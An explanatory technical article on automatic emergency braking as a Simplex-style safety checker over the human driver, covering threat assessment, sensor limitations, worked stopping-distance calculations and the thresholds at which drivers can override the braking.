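# Automatic emergency braking as a safety checker over the human driver

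## What does it mean to say that automatic braking supervises the driver?

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is a car safety system that applies the brakes, or strengthens the driver's own braking, when its software computes that a collision with something ahead is imminent. Like some other driver aids, it does nothing for almost all of a journey and then acts for a second or two. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Performance in the Context of Common Crash Scenarios* (2022), a test report from the American motoring club, lists the Japanese-market Honda Inspire and the Mercedes-Benz S-Class, both in 2003, as the first cars with AEB. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Emergency Braking* dates the early Mercedes version to the 2005 S-Class, which used radar to detect obstacles, warned the driver and primed the brakes for when the driver used them. The dates probably differ because people disagree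 about how much a system must do to count as AEB.

A Toyota owner's story in Torque News' *My 2024 Toyota RAV4 Went Full Panic Mode* shows the usual sequence. He was driving at about 90 km/h and had just come off a curved link road onto a freeway when he met stopped traffic. Warning lights flashed and the car beeped, but he did not brake. He says he closed his eyes and waited for the impact, and when he opened them the car had stopped about two inches short of the vehicle in front. The story rests on his word alone, but he seems to have been caught by surprise, and there is no sign that he was using a phone. InsideEVs' *Tesla Auto Emergency Braking Saves Model 3 From Crash* describes a milder case in which the driver appears to have been inattentive. That car also stopped itself, although the video suggests that an attentive driver could have stopped in time.

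Forward collision warning is a separate function from AEB. It alerts the driver with a sound or light before AEB acts, and leaves the braking to the driver. Its value depends on how early it comes, which engineers measure as time to collision, the gap to the object ahead divided by the closing speed. A car doing 90 km/h, or 25 metres per second, towards a stationary car 50 metres away has a time to collision of two seconds. The Autopian's *Your Automatic Emergency Braking System Might Be Worse Than You Thought* reports that a car must give its alert at least 2.1 seconds before the potential impact to score "Good" in a test by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American body funded by insurers.

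Lane-keeping correction is the sideways counterpart of AEB. It briefly steers or brakes to return a drifting car to its lane. Lane centring differs because it steers continuously and so takes over part of the driving.

Carmakers use radar, cameras or both to detect obstacles ahead. Tesla gave up radar and now relies on cameras alone, according to CarExpert's *Tesla crashes into stationary car*. Lane-keeping correction usually depends on a camera that detects the painted lines, so it can fail where the paint is worn or hidden. Transport Canada's *How this technology works* cautions owners that AEB may not work in all weather, traffic and road conditions, may only make a collision less severe, and does not replace their attention.

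### The Simplex architecture

Control engineering has a well-developed theory of arrangements like this one. In the Simplex architecture, a simple, trusted controller takes over from a capable but unverified one when a monitor predicts that the system is about to become unsafe. The idea goes back to *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995), written at Carnegie Mellon University. Engineers first used it to upgrade control software in a running system. They could install an untested controller because an older one was ready to take over. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Sha, 2001) turned the technique into a general argument about reliability.

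The argument starts from a rival remedy. If one program might contain errors, a team can write several versions independently and let them vote. The University of Illinois lecture *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, which draws on Sha's slides, objects that budgets are finite, that complexity breeds bugs, and that the last few bugs are the hardest to find. It proposes the formula

R = e^(−kCt/E)

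where R is the probability that a program runs without failure for a time t, C is its complexity, E is the effort that the team spends on it and k is a constant.

If a team spends its whole budget on one program, and that program fails on average once in ten years, it has a 90.5% chance of running for a year without failing. If the team divides the same budget among three versions and takes a majority vote, each version fails three times as often and the chance drops to 83.3%. If the team instead spends half the budget on the original program and half on a backup that is a tenth as complex and only has to keep the system safe, the chance that at least one of them works through the year is 99.6%.

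That last figure assumes that the two programs fail independently and that something always picks the working one. It depends heavily on the second assumption, which much of the later research concerns. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022), which tests the architecture on autonomous vehicles, identifies the design of the switching logic as the key challenge. In that paper's terms, the complex controller normally runs the system and performs well, but comes with no proof of safety. The safety controller performs less well but is simple enough to verify. The switching logic decides which of them is in charge and, as *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes, returns control to the complex controller once the system is safe and stable again. Here, "checker" means the switching logic and the safety controller together.

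*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the list through a verified interface that prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items. They check that the result is in order, which takes far less work than sorting. If the fast program exceeds its time limit or gets the order wrong, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is therefore correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha points out that a person could take the fast program's place.

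Driving a car or flying an aircraft lacks this final check, because nobody can look at a single steering command and certify it as correct. Sha's monitor instead checks where the command would leave the system. It rejects any command that might take the system outside the region where the safety controller can stabilise it, and allows any other command without proof that it is correct. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as a real example. Its sophisticated normal flight controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, which uses control laws from the older 747, can handle.

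A car is in a recoverable state if the emergency action, started now, can still prevent a crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car still satisfies the safety constraint because it has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The paper writes C_A for the set of all states that satisfy the constraints, and C_S for a subset of C_A that the system never leaves once it is inside, given a particular controller and the limits of its actuators. For a checker, only states in C_S count as safe.

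Whether a state is recoverable therefore depends on who brakes and how soon. In *Method for Allocating Control in a System of Systems*, a patent on dividing control between a driver and a computer, Kopetz (2016) tabulates stopping distances, assuming that a driver takes one second to begin braking and a computer takes a tenth of a second. At 100 km/h the driver needs 70.7 metres to stop and the computer needs 45.6. If a stationary car is between those distances, a driver who notices it only now cannot stop in time, but an automatic system can. This would be the case for a car 60 metres ahead, with a time to collision of about 2.2 seconds.

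### The driver as the unverified component

The literature freely puts people in the role that engineers created for untested software. Sha lists human operators among the components that nobody can verify. One of his examples is a surgical patient who presses a button to control an infusion pump of potentially lethal painkillers. The pump as a whole must be safe whatever the patient does. Hobbs and colleagues also allow the primary controller to be a human operator. One of their examples is Auto GCAS, which pulls a fighter jet out of a dive when its pilot does not. They stress that the checker's guarantee does not depend on how the primary controller works internally, which makes the architecture attractive for supervising people, since engineers cannot inspect how a person makes decisions.

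On the road, the parts correspond roughly as follows.

| Part of the Simplex architecture | Counterpart in the car |
|---|---|
| Complex controller | The human driver |
| Safety controller | Hard braking (AEB), or a brief steering or braking input (lane-keeping correction) |
| Switching logic | Radar or cameras, with software that estimates how close a crash is |
| Recoverable state | A gap and closing speed at which emergency braking still avoids the crash |
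| Return of control | The end of the intervention, or an override by the driver |

The recoverable-state row fits least well. A textbook checker acts before the system leaves the recoverable states, but AEB tends to brake late. An IEEE Spectrum writer who rode in a test vehicle at the 2013 Frankfurt Motor Show was struck by how late it braked. Since AEB sometimes only softens a collision, some of its interventions must begin after braking could no longer prevent the crash. These interventions can still prevent injuries, but the theory's guarantee doesn't apply to them.

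One larger difference is that the human is already good at the task. In a year-long field study for NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, 169 truck drivers covered over 3 million miles without a rear-end crash of the type their collision avoidance systems address. The systems were active throughout, so the result cannot show how the drivers would have done alone, but it does show how rarely the situation a checker is built for arises. Even a low error rate in ordinary traffic could therefore produce more mistaken interventions than useful ones.

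The driver can also override the checker, which means cancelling or suppressing its action with an input such as pressing the accelerator or steering. In the pure architecture this would be a defect. Sha's list of things to verify includes protection, meaning that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, and a driver pressing the wrong pedal in a panic is such a fault. Whether an override does more good than harm depends on how often the driver is right when the driver and the checker disagree.

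The public case for AEB rests on track tests and crash records, and the checker in a production car comes without a formal proof. *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture* (Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a design that merely assumes its safety controller is correct loses all the guarantees the architecture was meant to provide. Proof is possible for a simplified model. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance* (Slagel, White and colleagues, 2024), which describes work at NASA, formalises Simplex and illustrates the framework on an automatic vehicle braking system as a proof of concept. Proving the same for a real car on a wet road at dusk is harder. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008), a dissertation that Sha supervised, concedes that Simplex cannot guarantee absolute safety. It protects only properties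 that the sensors can observe, and only against faults that the developers thought of.

### Two controllers and one set of brakes

Kopetz describes the driver and the computer as two largely independent control systems that act on the same vehicle, each with its own sensory input and strategy. When their strategies differ, the combination can behave in unintended ways.

His example is an overtaking manoeuvre on a two-lane road. The driver has almost passed a truck when an oncoming vehicle appears. The driver wants to accelerate and get back into lane, but the automatic braking system detects the oncoming vehicle and brakes, leaving the car beside the truck and in the oncoming vehicle's path. Either strategy might make sense for the driver or system following it, but the transfer of control halfway through causes the accident.

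Simplex can describe this failure, because whether a state is recoverable depends on the emergency action available. A checker that can only brake cannot recover from a situation that requires acceleration. A verified switching logic would have to intervene when the driver pulled out, or else wait until the manoeuvre was over. Kopetz doubts that engineers could list all such situations in advance.

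He proposes instead that only one party should control the car at any moment, and he uses two numbers to decide which. The criticality index depends on T, the time left before it is too late to act, and B, the time the car needs to brake to a halt. The index is 0 when T is more than 4B, 1 when T is less than B, and 1 − (T − B)/3B in between. The engagement index also runs from 0 to 1 and combines where the driver is looking with what the driver's hands and feet have just done. The driver has control when engagement exceeds criticality. The computer takes over only if criticality exceeds engagement and engagement has fallen below a set limit.

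At 100 km/h Kopetz puts B at 3.2 seconds, so with 6.4 seconds remaining the criticality is about 0.67. In his example table, a driver who scores 0.6 on both gaze and inputs has an engagement of 0.5, so the system could take control at that point. A fully engaged driver would keep control, as the overtaking case seems to require. An awkward result is that a driver who watches the road perfectly but touches none of the controls scores zero. These are illustrative numbers from a patent, and carmakers need not follow them, but they show that a good decision about whether to intervene may require information about the driver as well as the road.

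In the overtaking case, the checker brakes in front of an oncoming vehicle, which is the wrong response to a real threat. This error is neither a missed intervention, where the checker should have acted but did not or acted too late, nor a false intervention, where it acted with no real threat present. Such errors are probably uncommon, but a count of missed and false interventions would overlook them.

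The ordinary cases can be hard to classify as well. CarExpert discusses a Tesla Model 3 that ran into the back of a stationary vehicle at traffic lights. Many viewers of the footage blamed the safety systems, but CarExpert argues that the car could not have stopped in time. If the collision was already unavoidable when the sensors could first have detected the obstacle, it is weak evidence about the checker's judgement, although earlier braking might still have reduced the damage. Drivers also complain of phantom braking, a popular name for any unexplained braking. Cruise control and other automated features can cause it too, so these complaints do not measure false interventions by AEB.

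False interventions also appear in the theoretical literature. Maderbacher and colleagues explain that verification methods tend to be cautious and so mark too few states as recoverable, which causes the switching logic to take control away from the complex controller unnecessarily. A proof of safety does not prevent this, and may even encourage it.

### Who checks whom

In manual driving there is one layer of supervision, with AEB checking the human driver. AEB can work without any automated driving feature running. InsideEVs' *'The Car Stopped Itself'* reports on a Tesla Model Y that braked during a left turn as another vehicle ran a red light, while neither of Tesla's two driving-automation packages, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, was engaged.

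Level 2 automation steers and controls speed together, while the human must watch the road and remains responsible. The automation is now the complex controller, and the human is its checker, expected to notice a mistake and take over. AEB typically stays active beneath both and can brake if the automation errs and the human fails to catch it. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) analyses a similar stack, with a main controller and two successive fallbacks, each with its own switching condition and margin. Both of those fallbacks are programs with formal rules, whereas the upper fallback in a Level 2 car is a person who may have had nothing to do for an hour. Kopetz's one second is a typical figure for the driver of an ordinary car and may not apply to that person.

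As automation increases, the driver's role gradually shrinks. *The Safe State* (2015), a slide deck from the car software supplier Elektrobit, covers functions that require the driver to stay engaged, functions that give the driver several seconds or a couple of minutes to take back control, and cars whose occupants may sleep.

In a driverless car, the complex controller may be a learned driving policy, which is software that gets its behaviour mainly from training data instead of hand-written rules. Engineers cannot verify it any more than they can verify a person, so *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) places a safety monitor and a simple safe controller around learning-based components. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, such a monitor computes the set of positions the vehicle could reach in the near future, and switches to the safety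 controller if that set touches an obstacle or overlaps with the positions another vehicle could reach.

The diagram is almost the same when a learned policy replaces the human driver. Carmakers let a human driver override AEB by pressing the accelerator because they decided, for reasons of law and trust, that the person should often prevail. Engineers can choose whether to give a learned policy the same power. If they withhold it, there is nobody in the driving seat to cancel a false intervention or to brake when the checker misses a hazard.

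## How does the system decide that the driver has failed?

In most published designs for automatic emergency braking, the software estimates where the car and the object ahead will be over the next second or two, works out what the driver could still do to avoid a collision, and brakes when almost no options are left. It does not look for signs of failure in the driver, so it may be unable to distinguish a driver who is about to swerve from one who is asleep until very late.

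Much of this work comes from Volvo Cars and two Swedish universities, Linköping and Chalmers. In *Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems*, Jansson, Johansson and Gustafsson (2002) aim to avoid all collisions and never make a faulty intervention, but concede that no design can fully achieve both. They give priority to preventing faulty interventions, partly because drivers would not accept a car that brakes needlessly and partly because the law requires that the system itself cause no hazard. Their system must therefore not brake while the driver can still avoid the collision by braking or steering. Most of the late timing described below follows from that rule.

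### Detecting and tracking the object

A radar measures an object's distance, its bearing and how fast the distance is changing. A camera measures bearing and elevation, and image-processing software can also classify the object. In Volvo Cars' Collision Warning with Full Auto Brake, the radar detects objects and measures their distance, and the camera determines what they are.

Single readings are noisy, so the software follows each object over time with a Kalman filter. The filter predicts where the object should be now, compares the prediction with the new reading and settles on a value in between. For one directly measured quantity, such as distance, the rule is

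estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P/(P + R)

where P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. Suppose the filter predicts a distance of 40 metres with a variance of 1, and the radar measures 41 metres with a variance of 0.25. K is then 0.8 and the new estimate is 40.8 metres. A noisier radar would pull the estimate less far from the prediction.

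Jansson and colleagues use a filter that tracks two coordinates of position, two of velocity, and the rate of turn. They assume that vehicles travel along straight lines and circular arcs, and they model a driver's change from one to the other as random noise.

But tracking takes time. The sensors on the team's test car, a Volvo V70, updated ten times a second. When the team drove it through city and motorway traffic with automatic braking disabled, the software still called for some faulty interventions, mostly at low speed with many objects close by. These seemed to come from bad measurements, false targets or objects that the filter had only just begun to follow. The team found no clear case where the filter had followed the object for several readings. Waiting for a few more readings would probably have removed many of these errors, but three more readings take 0.3 seconds, during which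 a car at 100 km/h travels 8.3 metres.

Combining two sensors, which engineers call fusion, involves a similar trade-off. The V70 carried a radar and a laser radar, and it braked only if both detected the obstacle, because a radar can receive a strong echo from something as harmless as a tin can. But the laser radar had trouble detecting the inflatable car used as a crash target, and on some runs the V70 failed to brake for it. This trade-off is hard to avoid. If two independent sensors each miss 5% of real obstacles, a rule that requires both will miss nearly 10%, and a rule that accepts either will react to nearly twice as many false targets as one sensor alone.

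### Predicting paths and measuring the threat

To predict a path, the software runs the filter forward without new readings. Each step adds uncertainty, so the area where the other vehicle is likely to be grows. Jansson and colleagues predict no more than 1.5 seconds ahead because, by their figures, a collision further off than that can still be avoided.

They then compute the probability of a collision:

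P(collision) = ∬_D f(x, y) dx dy

Here f is the probability density of the other vehicle's position relative to the car, and D is the set of relative positions at which the two would overlap. In principle, the system brakes when the probability of overlap reaches one. Since the estimate is never certain, a working system needs a threshold slightly below one.

Jansson and Gustafsson (2002), in *A Probabilistic Approach to Collision Risk Estimation for Passenger Vehicles*, explain how they chose their threshold. They simulated three near misses at speeds from 10 to 150 km/h, ten times at each speed. In the first, two cars approach head-on and the driver turns away at the last moment. In the second, the car in front brakes hard and then swerves out of the way. In the third, the driver changes lane just as an oncoming vehicle passes in the lane beyond. They set the threshold high enough that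 the system never braked in any of these simulations. Because they tuned the threshold to get this result, the drives in real traffic are a better test.

Simpler measures need only the distance d and the closing speed v. One is time to collision, d/v. Another is required deceleration, the constant braking that would just prevent contact. For a stationary object it is

a_required = v²/2d

because a car that brakes steadily at a rate a travels v²/2a before it stops. If the car ahead is moving at a steady speed, v becomes the closing speed. If the car ahead is also braking, its deceleration adds to the requirement for as long as it keeps moving.

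Required deceleration is a better guide than time to collision to whether braking will work. To avoid a stationary car one second ahead, a driver at 50 km/h needs to brake at 6.9 m/s², which is possible with good tyres on dry asphalt. At 100 km/h, a driver one second away needs to brake at 13.9 m/s², which an ordinary car cannot reach.

Neither measure considers steering. A driver who needs to move sideways by a distance y, and can accelerate sideways at a rate a_y, needs a time of √(2y/a_y). The last distances at which each escape still works are therefore

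- braking: d_brake = v²/2a
- steering: d_steer = v√(2y/a_y)

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, while the distance needed to steer around an obstacle grows only in proportion to speed. Jansson and colleagues plot both for an obstacle two metres wide and find that the curves cross at around 50 km/h. Below that speed, the driver can still brake in time when it is too late to steer, and above it the reverse is true.

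*Verification of Collision Avoidance Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Nilsson, Fredriksson and Ödblom, 2014) expresses these limits as ratios. The brake threat number is the deceleration the car needs divided by the most it can achieve, and there is a steer threat number for each side. A value above 1 means that the manoeuvre can no longer prevent the collision. The paper's example system intervenes only when the smallest of the three numbers reaches 1, so it does not brake while the driver can still avoid the collision by braking or by steering to either side.

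Drivers in real traffic can avoid a collision in more ways than these formulas cover. The algorithm of Brännström, Coelingh and Sjöberg (2010), in *Model-Based Threat Assessment for Avoiding Arbitrary Vehicle Collisions*, represents the driver's car as a rectangle and the obstacle as a polygon that can move, turn and change shape over time. It then estimates which steering, braking or accelerating manoeuvres would still avoid a collision. An earlier conference paper, *Threat assessment for avoiding collisions with turning vehicles* (2009), solves the problem separately at each future instant and combines the answers over the whole prediction period. Including acceleration matters for Kopetz's overtaking driver, who needs to speed up to get back into lane. If the algorithm estimates that accelerating would work, that is a reason for the system not to brake.

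Brännström and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation and on data from real traffic and staged collisions. They report that it timed the start of braking in rear-end situations better than conventional methods. The decision rule is close to the one in the 2002 work. *On Threat Assessment and Decision-Making for Avoiding Automotive Vehicle Collisions* (Brännström, 2009) describes a system that first estimates how the driver could avoid the collision, then applies the brakes if hard braking is the only option left.

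### From warning to full braking

Volvo Cars' *Collision warning system*, an owner's manual for the V40, describes how the car responds in stages as the threat rises. The car first flashes a red light and makes a sound. If the risk keeps growing, it applies the brakes lightly to prepare them, which the driver may feel as a slight jolt. If the driver then presses the pedal quickly, the car brakes fully, and if the driver brakes too gently, the car adds force. Finally, if the driver has not begun to avoid the collision, the car brakes automatically.

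A warning has to come earlier than automatic braking because the driver needs time to react. If the driver takes time t to begin braking, the warning must come at a distance of at least vt + v²/2a, where v is the car's speed and a is its deceleration. With Kopetz's one second for t and braking at 9 m/s², that is about 71 metres at 100 km/h, or 2.5 seconds before the collision. The 2.1-second alert that earns a "Good" from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety would let the same driver stop in time only at speeds up to about 71 km/h. At higher speeds, the driver would have to steer away or would collide at reduced speed.

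NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, the American rule that makes AEB compulsory, includes both automatic and supplementary braking in AEB. Automatic braking is for a driver who does not respond to the warning, while supplementary braking adds force when the driver brakes too weakly. Weak braking is one of the few direct signs of failure that an ordinary car can measure, because the car can compare the driver's braking with the deceleration required.

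Full braking has become much more effective since the first prototypes. In tests against the inflatable car, the V70 slowed by only 10 to 17 km/h from initial speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. It decelerated at 5 to 7 m/s², and Jansson and colleagues estimated that brakes quickly reaching 10 m/s² would remove about another 10 km/h. Eight years later, Coelingh, Eidehall and Bengtsson (2010), in *Collision Warning with Full Auto Brake and Pedestrian Detection*, described a Volvo system already on sale that could avoid collisions at up to 35 km/h and reduce impact speed by 35 km/h. They say that braking had become earlier and stronger by then.

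### A stationary car at 100 km/h

Suppose a car approaches a stationary car on a straight, dry road, and the adjacent lane is free. The moving car can brake at 9 m/s² and accelerate sideways at 7 m/s². It must move 2 metres sideways to get past. The sensors, brakes and driver all act instantly.

At 100 km/h, or 27.8 m/s, the car needs 43 metres to stop. Moving sideways takes 0.76 seconds, so the driver can still steer around the obstacle until the car is 21 metres from it. The table shows the car's approach.

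| Distance to the stationary car | Time to collision | Brake threat number | Steer threat number | Result if full braking starts here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | 2.2 s | 0.71 | 0.12 | Stops with 17 m to spare |
| 43 m | 1.5 s | 1.0 | 0.24 | Just stops |
| 30 m | 1.1 s | 1.4 | 0.49 | Hits at 55 km/h |
| 21 m | 0.76 s | 2.0 | 1.0 | Hits at 71 km/h |

The impact speeds come from √(v² − 2ad). If the system waits until neither braking nor steering can avoid the collision, it starts braking at 21 metres and the car hits at about 71 km/h. That still removes about half of the car's kinetic energy, which could make a large difference to the people inside. Braking equally hard from 22 metres earlier would have prevented the collision.

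At 50 km/h the conflict almost disappears. Avoiding the obstacle takes 10.7 metres by braking and 10.5 by steering, so a system that waits until the driver can do neither hits it at only about 7 km/h. The two distances are equal at 49 km/h, close to the crossing point that Jansson and colleagues found. Below 49 km/h, the system can wait until the driver can no longer avoid the collision and still stop in time.

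Brake delay raises the impact speed considerably. Jansson and Gustafsson give about 0.3 seconds for the V70's brakes to reach full pressure. If there is no braking during that time, a car at 100 km/h travels another 8.3 metres before it starts to slow and needs 51 metres in total to stop. If the system triggers at 21 metres, the car hits at 84 km/h, or at about 78 km/h if pressure builds evenly over the 0.3 seconds. The effect is larger at 50 km/h, where the full delay raises the impact speed from 7 to 32 km/h.

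The delay also lowers the maximum speed at which the system can wait for both escapes to close and still avoid the collision, from 49 km/h to about 30 km/h. Coelingh and colleagues report a similar figure, 35 km/h, for their production car. The match may be partly luck, because their car may not share these assumptions, but it suggests that the simple model captures the main constraint.

Engineers can allow for a known delay by setting the system to trigger 0.3 seconds sooner, at 29 metres in the 100 km/h case. A driver with perfect reactions could still steer clear at that point, so it would be less certain that the intervention was necessary.

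### Switching early and switching late

At 100 km/h, braking can no longer prevent a crash once the car is within 43 metres of the obstacle, or 51 metres with the delay included. A textbook Simplex checker takes control before that point. An AEB system that waits because the driver may yet steer does nothing until 21 metres. For the last 22 metres before it acts, the system can no longer prevent the crash by braking, though the driver may still be able to avoid it by steering.

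In the S60 owner's manual, Volvo Cars says it designed the system to activate "as late as possible" to avoid unnecessary intervention. According to *Collision warning*, a Volvo manual for the V70, the car brakes automatically if a collision is unavoidable and the driver has neither braked in time nor steered around the obstacle.

Jansson and Gustafsson count an intervention as faulty if the driver would have avoided the collision without help, even if the obstacle was real. Nobody can observe what the driver would have done, so they conclude that a system can rule out faulty interventions only by waiting until the collision is unavoidable.

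Nilsson and colleagues make the standard exact by sorting situations into three sets. In the safe set, the driver has some response that avoids a collision whatever the other vehicle does. In the unsafe set, a collision will happen whatever anyone does. The conflict set lies between these two, and there the outcome depends on the other vehicle, so no single decision is correct. An intervention is unnecessary if it begins in the safe set, and the system has missed an intervention if it does nothing in the unsafe set.

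By this standard, braking 43 metres from the stationary car would count as unnecessary, because a driver could still get clear with a sideways acceleration of only 1.7 m/s². Yet that is the checker's last chance to prevent a crash by itself. A system that passed this kind of verification could still hit the car at 71 km/h. The proof would show that the system does not brake while the driver can still avoid the crash, which is a different property from the one Simplex is meant to guarantee.

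Their example system passes on a simple model of motion with perfect measurements. When measurements contain errors, they can rule out unnecessary interventions over the entire safe set only if the error in measured distance stays within 0.25 metres. Much larger errors are harmless in some parts of the set, so engineers can use the computation to decide where to concentrate their testing.

The system could brake earlier without overruling capable drivers if it could tell which drivers were not about to act. The worked example assumed that the driver could steer instantly. A driver who has not noticed the stationary car, and needs a second to react, must notice it at least 49 metres away to steer clear. If the system could be sure at 49 metres that the driver was unaware, it could brake at once without interrupting a steering manoeuvre that would have worked. The car would stop in time if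 there were no delay, but with the 0.3-second delay it would hit at about 24 km/h, compared with 84 km/h if the system waited until 21 metres.

Brännström's group described a system that estimates distraction from the driver's steering and brakes earlier when it classes the driver as distracted (*A situation and threat assessment algorithm for a rear-end collision avoidance system*, 2008). Brännström's *Decision-Making in Automotive Collision Avoidance Systems* (2011) adds a framework that weighs both how necessary an intervention is and how likely the driver is to accept it. Both works report earlier braking for distracted drivers without a significant rise in unnecessary interventions. The approach resembles Kopetz's engagement index and probably has the same problem with attentive drivers who barely touch the controls.

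Regulation also pushes towards earlier braking. A system that waited until the driver could no longer avoid a crash by steering could hardly meet NHTSA's no-contact requirement, which applies at speeds up to 62 mph (100 km/h), the speed in the example.

### What NASA proved about braking

Slagel and colleagues at NASA give an example of early switching with a complete safety argument. A vehicle starts at rest and moves along a line towards a wall, and it must never come closer to the wall than a set distance. An untrusted controller may accelerate it in any way up to a limit A. The trusted controller only brakes, at exactly A.

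If L is the distance from the start to the nearest permitted point, the trusted controller can take over safely as long as the vehicle has gone no further than L/2 and is moving no faster than √(AL). A vehicle that accelerates from rest at A reaches √(AL) at L/2, and braking at A then stops it within the remaining L/2. With L at 100 metres and A at 5 m/s², the vehicle passes 50 metres at no more than 22.4 m/s, about 80 km/h, and stops by the 100-metre point.

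The monitor checks the vehicle only at intervals, so it must switch a little before the halfway mark. If it checks every tenth of a second, a vehicle near top speed can travel 2.2 metres between checks. Slagel and colleagues say that trying to prove safety led them to the limit on the time between checks.

The proof has three parts. First, the vehicle starts in a safe state. Second, whatever the untrusted controller does between checks, the vehicle stays safe and either still passes the monitor's test or is in a state from which the trusted controller can take over. Third, from any such state, the trusted controller keeps the vehicle safe for as long as it runs. The proof uses only one fact about the untrusted controller, its acceleration limit, so that controller could be a person or a neural network.

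A road car can meet that particular assumption, since its engine and weight limit how fast it can accelerate. It cannot meet several of the others:

- The wall is fixed, and the monitor has exact values for the vehicle's position and speed. A road car has to estimate where the obstacle is, and the obstacle may move.
- Braking is always exactly A and begins at once. The V70's brakes ranged from 5 to 7 m/s², which at 100 km/h means a stopping distance of anywhere from 55 to 77 metres, before any delay.
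- The vehicle starts at rest with room to stop. On a road an obstacle can appear inside the stopping distance, as in one of Jansson and Gustafsson's simulations, where an object jumps out 10 metres ahead of the car. No switching rule can make that state recoverable.
- Unneeded braking has no cost. The monitor switches at the halfway mark whatever the speed, so it would brake even a vehicle that was creeping past at walking pace.

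The last assumption would trouble drivers most. The model also has no steering, so it doesn't account for the possibility that the driver might go around the wall. Engineers could relax the position rule and base the decision to brake on required deceleration instead. This would let slow vehicles come closer, but at high speed a checker that guaranteed a stop would still have to act before an attentive driver needed to.

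In research at MIT with Toyota, Forghani, McNew and colleagues replace the absolute guarantee of safety with a chosen probability of safety. Their paper, *Design of driver-assist systems under probabilistic safety specifications near stop signs*, covers a car following another towards a stop sign, a junction or a speed bump, where the car in front will probably slow down. They use recorded driving in Ann Arbor, Michigan, to learn how hard drivers tend to brake in these places. The supervisor overrides the driver as late as it can while still avoiding a collision in, say, 95% of cases.

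The calculation is manageable because the cars only move forwards and harder braking always shortens the distance travelled. If the hardest braking cannot achieve the chosen probability of a safe outcome, no other action can, so the supervisor has to test only one emergency action. In simulations on separate driving data, the share of safe outcomes was always within five percentage points of the chosen probability.

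This is much closer to Simplex than the Volvo designs are, since the supervisor acts while its own braking can still prevent a collision. If the following vehicle is heavy and close and cannot slow down as quickly as the car in front, the supervisor may have to brake before that car does. The driver would not yet see a reason for such braking, and Forghani and colleagues acknowledge that a driver is more likely to regard it as a false activation.

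### Why the system makes mistakes

Even with an ideal switching rule, the system would make mistakes because it acts on an estimate of the road. A wrong estimate can make a harmless scene look dangerous or hide a real danger, and many of the technical causes of wrong estimates lead to both errors.

Stationary objects are a persistent problem for radar. Every stationary object straight ahead approaches a moving car at the car's own speed, so the radar cannot use speed to distinguish a stopped car from a road sign or a metal cover in the road. The more heavily engineers program the system to discount stationary echoes, the less often it brakes unnecessarily, but the more likely it is to miss a stopped car.

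The millimetre radar that Jansson and colleagues describe measures distance and bearing but not height, so a steel overpass and an obstacle on the road can produce similar readings. The problem is worse where the road dips or climbs, because the overpass may then be level with the sensor. A camera can help tell the two apart, but a sharp shadow across the road can look like the edge of a solid object, and a dark vehicle in deep shade may have hardly any visible edge.

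On a curve, a vehicle straight ahead of the sensor may not be in the car's path. Over a distance d, a bend of radius R shifts the lane sideways by roughly d²/2R. On a bend with a radius of 300 metres, an object 43 metres straight ahead is about 3 metres to the side of the car's path, in the next lane or on the verge. If the software predicts a straight path, it may brake for that object and overlook a stopped car further round the bend. In a steady bend, the software usually corrects for this using the car's turn rate, but at the entrance the car has not begun to turn, so there is no turn rate to measure.

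A misaligned sensor has a similar effect on a straight road. An error of 2 degrees, which a knock to the bumper might cause, shifts the apparent position of an object 43 metres away by 1.5 metres. That could make a parked car appear to be in the lane or a real obstacle appear to be outside it. The software also needs an object's width to work out when the driver can no longer steer around it. Overestimating the necessary sideways move by half a metre moves the trigger point at 100 km/h from 21 metres to about 23.5, while underestimating the width makes the system brake later.

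Both of the V70's sensors lost their target at short range. Their field of view was about 8 degrees wide, which covers only 1.4 metres across at a distance of 10 metres, less than the width of a car. In one simulation, the car in front braked hard while half a metre off-centre. At low speeds the system never intervened, because the target left the field of view before the software reached a decision. Jansson and colleagues suggest that a sensor with a shorter range and a wider view might suit the task better.

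Pedestrians are harder to identify than cars. According to a Volvo S60 manual, the camera looks for the outline of a body and a human pattern of movement. It needs to see the whole person, who must be at least 80 centimetres tall, and it cannot detect someone carrying a large object. Pedestrian detection switches off in darkness and in tunnels, even under street lighting. This is a serious gap because 77% of American pedestrian deaths occur in the dark, according to NHTSA. The agency's rule requires systems to avoid pedestrians in dark test conditions as well, and most manufacturers must comply from September 2029.

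## Who has the last word when driver and system disagree?

In most production cars, the driver can override automatic emergency braking. Seiniger (2021), in slides on the United Nations braking rules, explains that this is because the system may have miscalculated the crash and cannot reliably detect what the driver intends. The brakes typically come on one to two seconds before the calculated collision, so the driver has little time to respond, and the system has to infer from the pedals and steering wheel whether the driver wants to override it.

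### Which inputs cancel the braking

BEA-TT, the French bureau that investigates land transport accidents, obtained Tesla's exact thresholds while investigating a fatal crash in Paris in 2021. Any one of these inputs cancels AEB in the Model 3 involved:

| Control | Input that cancels the braking |
|---|---|
| Accelerator | Pressing it beyond 90% of its travel, or more than 50% beyond its position when AEB began |
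| Steering wheel | Turning it faster than 200 degrees per second, or more than 50 degrees from its angle when AEB began |
| Brake pedal | Letting go of it half a second or more after AEB began |

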